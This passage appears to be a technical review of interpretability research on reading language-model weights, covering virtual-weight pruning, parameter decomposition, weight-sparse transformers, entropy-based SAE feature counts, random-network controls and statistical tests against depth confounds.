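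Most virtual weights can be removed without raising the loss much. When the researchers removed the least effective 70%, the loss rose by 0.01 nats, and when they removed 85%, it rose by 0.07. For comparison, the full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every level of pruning.

The remaining model is still very large. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections. If so, the number of helpful weights reflects the chosen description more than the number of features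 in the model.

### What this means for reading weights without data

Effectiveness is the product of $w^2$, which we can learn from the weights, and the average of $s^2p(1-p)$, which requires text. Magnitude is a poor guide to effectiveness when this average varies widely between connections, as it does for the weights from "IN". Their median magnitude is about a third of the largest, but their median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest. Since the weight is squared, magnitude explains a factor of only about nine, so most of the difference comes from the text. Turner and colleagues needed 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness, and helpfulness requires data too.

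The problem does not depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the connection from "IN" to "utions" runs directly between tokens and involves no learned features. Larger models may well have the same problem. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They did not measure whether these weights affect the loss, so this is weaker evidence of interference.

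Lists of top tokens from vocabulary projections need the same caution, including those that ROTATE finds by searching for extreme scores. WeightLens filters out false candidates by running the model on them. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that few features passed this check, although only about six were active at a time. Sparse activation evidently doesn't guarantee that we can understand a feature from its weights.

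### Splitting weight matrices into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition starts from the weight matrices instead of a set of features, and looks for simpler matrices that add up to them. The difficulty is that every matrix can be split in many ways. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

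If every input is a multiple of $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the first split needs only one piece for each input, while the second always needs both. If every input is a multiple of $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, the reverse is true. The matrix is the same in both cases, so we can only tell from the inputs which split describes what the network does.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, developed at the company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as

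$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^T$ reads from one direction and writes to another, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. This resembles a singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than dimensions.

During training, a second network predicts how important each subcomponent is for each token in a text, from 0 to 1. VPD then weakens the unimportant subcomponents, either by random amounts or by amounts chosen to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's output. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low, discourage subcomponents that are important on many tokens, and keep the remainder small. Only the penalty on the remainder can be calculated without text.

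Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. An average token needed 205 of them.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed for an average token | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
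| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

The first and last layers have similar numbers of subcomponents, but processing an average token takes twice as many in the last layer, so the number of subcomponents in a layer doesn't determine how often the layer uses them.

The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in runs with half to four times as many available, so it doesn't simply depend on how many the method was given. It also isn't a count of features. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so the model seems to use only about half as many subcomponents as it has room for without superposition. The number may be this low partly because a subcomponent can have several functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed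 along $v_c$ or against it.

There is good evidence that at least some subcomponents have a real function. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes one that recognises the eyes of emoticons. When the researchers changed it to promote the letter "o", the model completed emoticons as shocked faces. The decomposition as a whole is less accurate. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after 12% of its training. An adversary with 160 optimisation steps could also change the output drastically by weakening supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

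Interpreting the connections still requires some data after the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate how strongly two subcomponents interact in an attention layer from their weight vectors, but they need the typical sign of each subcomponent's activation on text to determine whether the interaction raises or lowers attention. Turner and colleagues also expect interference in the virtual weights between subcomponents.

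A more basic objection is that the network's mechanisms may not add up to its weights. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features, which share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the mechanisms' weights would sum to 4. A decomposition therefore has to treat the doubling as one mechanism for both features. That is reasonable here but less so when features share weights only partly.

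VPD has also had trouble with larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which another was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2-small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20%. Their own method, which links each subcomponent to a feature learned from activations, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. They were testing a competing method, so they may have tuned theirs better. Still, using more information from activations made the decomposition work in larger models.

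### Training models with few weights

Another response is to train models with far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

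They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In its first step, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones.

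The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* names the absence of interference weights as the big advantage of this approach. Interference weights are absent if each neuron and each coordinate of the residual stream represents one feature. Gao and colleagues found that this often held only approximately. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

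Finding the circuits also required text, but Gao and colleagues hope to eventually trace them from the weights alone. This seems feasible for the string circuit, whose main parts have just 41 connections to the rest of the network. A circuit for counting nested brackets has 283 such connections, and they expect it to be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's actual computations. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

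In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether we can understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

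Their abstract says that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a short description of this kind. The rates were lower when they required a rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
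| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero MLP weights. A single weight in an ordinary model usually has a very small effect, which is hard to measure, and this may explain part of the difference. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appears to detect digits. Its nine nonzero input weights have separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron that seems to have one meaning can thus have input weights with several more specific meanings.

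### A cause of sparse activations, but not yet a predictor

Gao and colleagues found that activations in the residual stream become sparser as the weights do. They measured this sparsity by kurtosis because the entries are rarely exactly zero. One reason may be that fewer components write to each coordinate of the stream, so it is more often close to zero. Adding up many independent contributions brings the kurtosis close to 3, as it does for neurons that promote many concepts. If each contribution has a kurtosis of 103 and all are equally strong, a coordinate has a kurtosis of 3.1 with a thousand contributions and 13 with ten.

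The researchers chose the weight sparsity, so this is good evidence that sparse weights cause sparse activations in the residual stream. It isn't evidence about how often neurons fire, because the models allow only a quarter of the neurons in a layer to be active at a time. This limit doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, and if it was the same in all the models they compared, it can't explain the trend by itself.

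Weight sparsity can't be used as a predictor in ordinary models, because almost none of their weights are zero. The overall share of nonzero weights also can't explain differences between the layers of a sparse model, because Gao and colleagues set it to the same value in every matrix. In an ordinary transformer, rotating the residual stream changes how concentrated each neuron's input weights are on a few coordinates without changing when any neuron fires, so that concentration isn't a reliable predictor either.

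## Counting features from activations, and the controls a fair test needs

Testing whether a data-free statistic predicts feature density requires a separate estimate of how many features each layer holds. Nobody knows the true number for a trained language model, so the usual substitute is a count based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but this count has considerable errors.

### An entropy over latents

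An SAE has one hidden unit, called a latent, for each item in its learned dictionary. We could simply count the latents that ever activate, but a latent that fires once in a million tokens would then count as much as one that fires on every tenth token. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* weights latents by how much the SAE uses them. The method records a layer's activations on sample inputs, passes them through the SAE, and adds up the absolute activation $|z_{i,s}|$ of each latent $i$ over all samples $s$. Dividing by the total for all latents gives each latent's share:

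$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

The effective number of features $F$ is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and $\psi$ is its ratio to the number of neurons $N$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Suppose an SAE with four latents describes a layer of two neurons, and the latents' total activations are 8, 4, 2 and 2. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so $H$ is 1.21, $F$ is 3.36 and $\psi$ is 1.68. The table compares this case with a more even one and a less even one. It also gives the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which belongs to the same family of measures but gives small shares less weight than $F$ does.

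| Total activations | Latents in use | $F$ | Participation ratio | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8, 4, 2, 2 | 4 | 3.36 | 2.91 | 1.68 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.59 |

In the last row, $\psi$ is below 1 even though the layer has twice as many latents as neurons. It is safer to treat $F$ as a measure of diversity than as a number of neurons. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* cites Shannon's source coding theorem to describe $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but that theorem is about the length of messages. If four features vary independently, a linear readout without interference needs four dimensions, however rare three of the features are. The paper recommends comparing networks measured in the same way over interpreting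 $F$ as a literal count.

### How the count performs

The researchers first tested $F$ on 100 toy autoencoders of the kind introduced by Elhage and colleagues, each with 20 features and five hidden dimensions. They trained a 40-latent SAE on each network's activations and found a correlation of 0.94 between the resulting values of $\psi$ and reference values from the networks' weights. Feature sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among similar networks.

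They also tried $\|W\|_F^2/N$, the inverse of Elhage and colleagues' $D^*$. This worked very well on the toy networks' weights, where each column belongs to a known feature. On the SAEs' weights, it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 when the correct values were 1 to 4. An SAE's weights therefore can't simply replace the missing feature directions in a weight-based formula, partly because a latent can have large weights and never activate.

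The feature count stays low on tasks where superposition offers little benefit. When small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence had to fit their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions, $F$ settled at about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions than that, the networks began to fail and $\psi$ did not rise above 1, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input.

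The only layer-by-layer results for a language model are for Pythia-70M, which has six layers. The researchers used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. MLP outputs had the most effective features and attention outputs the fewest. Across layers, the number of effective features rose early, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell at the end.

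The study gives two different values for the peak, which was in the second MLP layer (layer 1). In the text, about 21,000 latents were active and $F$ was 5,600, while a figure caption gives 10,000 features, or 20 times the number of neurons. The ratio also depends on whether we divide by the 512 dimensions of the MLP's output, which the SAE reads, or by the layer's 2,048 hidden neurons.

| Count for the second MLP layer | Per output dimension | Per hidden neuron |
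|---|---|---|
| 5,600 effective features | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 effective features | 19.5 | 4.9 |
| 21,000 active latents | 41 | 10.3 |

The factor of 20 in the caption fits the output dimensions. It describes how densely the MLP writes features into the residual stream, not how many features share a neuron. A test of neuron biases or input norms would need SAEs trained on the hidden neurons' activations.

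The study also tracked $F$ during training, but only in a network with 48 hidden neurons that learned to add numbers modulo 53. This network memorised its training examples first and learned the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. $F$ dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. This was a single run, and there are no comparable measurements for a language model.

### Latents are not features

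$F$ depends only on how activation is divided among the latents. An SAE that used 3,200 latents equally would have an $F$ of 3,200 whether or not any of them matched a feature of the network.

SAEs can miss most features even under favourable conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

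$F$ is too low when one SAE latent responds to several features and too high when several latents represent one feature. Both faults are common. Splitting a latent of share $p$ into $n$ equal parts raises the entropy by $p\ln n$, so it multiplies $F$ by $n^{p}$. In the 8, 4, 2, 2 example, splitting the largest latent in two raises $F$ from 3.36 to 4.76, while splitting one of the smallest raises it only to 3.67.

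This makes recent evidence about the most heavily used latents especially concerning. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang examined more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on each input, which is close to $p_i$. To test whether a latent has a single meaning, they had a language model describe it and then use the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activate it. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest (guessing would give 17%). The gap is small, but it persisted when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies.

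The difference in redundancy was larger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their output directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many such near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some of these pairs fire in different contexts. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose", and they rarely fire together. Adding either latent's output direction to the model raised the score of the same word, "aim", by a similar amount. This pair is two features if we define a feature by its triggers, but one if we define it by its effects.

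Unusually large activations cause another kind of duplication. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports models in which up to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent or with many partly aligned ones whose other components cancel out. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most increased the loss had no match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

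Delisle and Tan did not compute $F$, but the same problem could affect it. Their GPT-2 SAEs typically used 65 latents for the dominant direction. If that direction accounted for a fifth of all latent activation, splitting that activation evenly among 65 latents instead of one would multiply $F$ by $65^{0.2}$, or about 2.3. The problem is much milder for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the kind that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* favours. In the eight models where Delisle and Tan tested a standard SAE of this kind, 95 to 100% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run.

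The total may also be more reproducible than the individual latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that differ between runs tend to lie in the same low-dimensional parts of the activation space. Most of these latents have little effect and respond to rare surface patterns, so they should contribute little to $F$.

Dictionary size is harder to deal with. In a 64-neuron network that computed parities, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, $F$ kept growing, and with a very strong one, the SAE suppressed the features altogether. A language model may have no such plateau. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the size of their transcoders, the number of latents in use increased with dictionary size. A comparison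 between layers should therefore use the same dictionary size and penalty for every layer, and should be repeated with other settings to check that the layers still rank in the same order.

The number of usable features depends on how the network reads them, so it can't be determined from the feature directions alone, even if they are known perfectly. In the smallest toy model, a ReLU readout could recover two rare features that shared one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that for on-off features stored this way, the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either. The layer therefore has two usable features per dimension with a ReLU readout and none with a linear one.

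### What random networks can imitate

A count of learned features should change when we destroy what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on common measures of SAE quality. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several others:

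- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- a similar copy that kept the trained embedding and unembedding
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with new random noise in place of each token's embedding, as a control that should score at chance

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream and 32 active at a time. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated that latent. A score of 0.5 means the judgments were no better than chance, and 1 means they were perfect.

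In the largest model, the results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, random weights scored lower. A latent can score highly without reflecting any learned computation. One latent in a randomised model responded only to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.96, and one in an untrained model responded to the token "old" and scored 0.97. Even a random network usually gives the same token similar activations each time, so an SAE can detect the token.

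Heap and colleagues did separate trained from randomised models with a simple extra measure, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. This entropy is low if the latent responds to a single token. It rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. This suggests that trained models have more abstract features in later layers, although a latent with several unrelated triggers would also have high entropy.

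Random layers can even make data look more superposed. Heap and colleagues created one dataset from 512 features in 256 dimensions and another from Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. SAEs could represent the first much more sparsely than the second. After both passed through a random two-layer MLP, the difference almost disappeared, because SAEs could represent the MLP's outputs fairly sparsely whatever the input. The random MLP also made real word vectors easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues did not calculate $F$, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* does not report it for a randomised Pythia-70M, so we don't know how much of the peak in the trained model's second MLP layer comes from training.

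Random controls work better when the researcher knows what to look for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes SAEs for a transformer trained on chess games. The SAEs scored 0.85 at recovering board positions, compared with 0.01 for a random transformer. In an early layer, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, whose positions one can guess without following the game.

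Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They required each latent's output direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and the SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones. Descriptions of their latents scored 0.87 instead of 0.90, and a test of editing facts gave 0.73 instead of 0.72. This limit still allows a lot of movement in high dimensions, because a vector can satisfy it and also reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting one. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was only about 0.6, and one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%. Training the directions therefore evidently matters, although it barely changes some standard scores.

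### Designing a test

A convincing test would fix the statistic, the target and the expected sign of the relationship before anyone measures activations. Otherwise it's easy to find a relationship by luck. Ten statistics and three targets make 30 pairs, and even if none were related, there would be a 79% chance that at least one reached $p < 0.05$, assuming the tests are independent.

For activation frequency and the number of meanings per neuron, the test should rank neurons within each layer. All neurons in a layer have the same depth, so depth can't explain the result. Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons in each layer, so even a correlation of 0.022 would be statistically significant. The important results are therefore the size of the correlation and the statistic's accuracy on neurons that weren't used to choose it.

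Feature density is a property of a whole layer, so it has to be tested by comparing layers, which leaves far fewer data points and many more rival explanations. Testing a model with random weights can rule out some of these explanations. Replacing each matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did, keeps the average squared norm of its rows almost the same. If average norm predicted $F$ equally well in the randomised model, the relationship would probably come from the scale of the weights, not from learned features.

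Shuffling can show whether a statistic contains information about individual neurons. If we shuffle the biases among a layer's neurons, the average bias stays the same, but each neuron gets another neuron's bias. A ratio such as $b/\|w\|$ should then rank the neurons less well. If it doesn't, the biases did not improve the ranking.

The test should also include a case with a known answer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, which can represent every feature without superposition. A weight-based measure still classified 8% of features as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82% at 0.99, because the networks had not trained for long enough. Without this case, the researchers could easily have mistaken incomplete training for an effect of sparsity.

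### Depth as a rival predictor

Any two quantities that fall steadily with depth will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Suppose a weight statistic and a feature count each have a correlation of −0.8 with depth and are otherwise unrelated. Their expected correlation with each other is 0.64. Pythia-1B has only 16 layers, and with 16 data points a correlation must exceed about 0.50 to reach $p < 0.05$, so a correlation of 0.64 would be significant even though it came entirely from depth.

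The partial correlation removes the part that depth explains. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the statistic and the count, and $r_{xd}$ and $r_{yd}$ are their correlations with depth, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot d} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.64, the partial correlation is zero. If the observed correlation is 0.80, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.44, which still isn't significant because the threshold has risen to about 0.51.

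This formula removes only a straight-line trend. The counts in Pythia-70M rise and fall more than once, so a fair test would also need to allow for curved trends, and each extra term raises the threshold. Neighbouring layers also tend to be similar, so 16 layers provide fewer than 16 independent observations. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so a correlation there would have to exceed 0.81 even before correcting for depth.

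Trends over time cause the same problem. Across checkpoints of the network that learned modular addition, $F$ had a correlation of 0.91 with another measure of complexity. Both declined over much of training, so a high correlation is not surprising.

Unreliable feature counts also limit the correlation a predictor can reach. If counts from two separately trained SAEs have a correlation of 0.6 across layers, even a perfect predictor of the underlying quantity would be expected to have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77, with either set of counts. Training several SAEs for each layer and averaging their counts would raise this limit.

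Testing more models would also help. The seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters have 146 layers in total, but these layers are too alike to count as independent tests. A better test would fit a rule based on the weight statistic to the smaller Pythia models, then apply it unchanged to the larger ones and to another family such as GPT-2 or OPT. A second rule, using only each layer's relative depth, would make predictions for the same layers. The weight statistic is useful only if its rule has a lower error than the depth rule on models that neither rule was fitted to.

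Changing how a network trains can separate a statistic from depth more directly, because the same layer can be compared across versions of the network. In the parity networks, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced $F$ by up to half. Adversarial training sometimes doubled $F$ on easy image tasks and cut it by up to 60% on harder ones. A weight statistic that changed with $F$ in the same layer across these versions would be much more convincing than one that only showed the same trend across layers.

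### Partial tests so far

No published study appears to have run such a test in full. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues compared biases and norms between layers only by eye. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues related the cosine between a neuron's input and output weight vectors to its measured activation frequency, but depth may explain part of that relationship because the most active neurons are mainly in early layers.

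*Emergent Specialization* (2025) found that neurons that strongly promote or suppress rare tokens had weights with heavier tails than randomly chosen control neurons. The researchers had already grouped the neurons by function, so the comparison doesn't show how many neurons with heavy-tailed weights have other functions.

For activation frequency, Tuomi's rankings by bias and input norm in Phi-2 come closest, because they compare neurons within a layer. But they cover only one model, and the norm's relationship with firing had an unexpected sign. Repeating the measurement in other model families would show whether that sign is general or specific to Phi-2, and would require only the weights and a count of how often each neuron fires.
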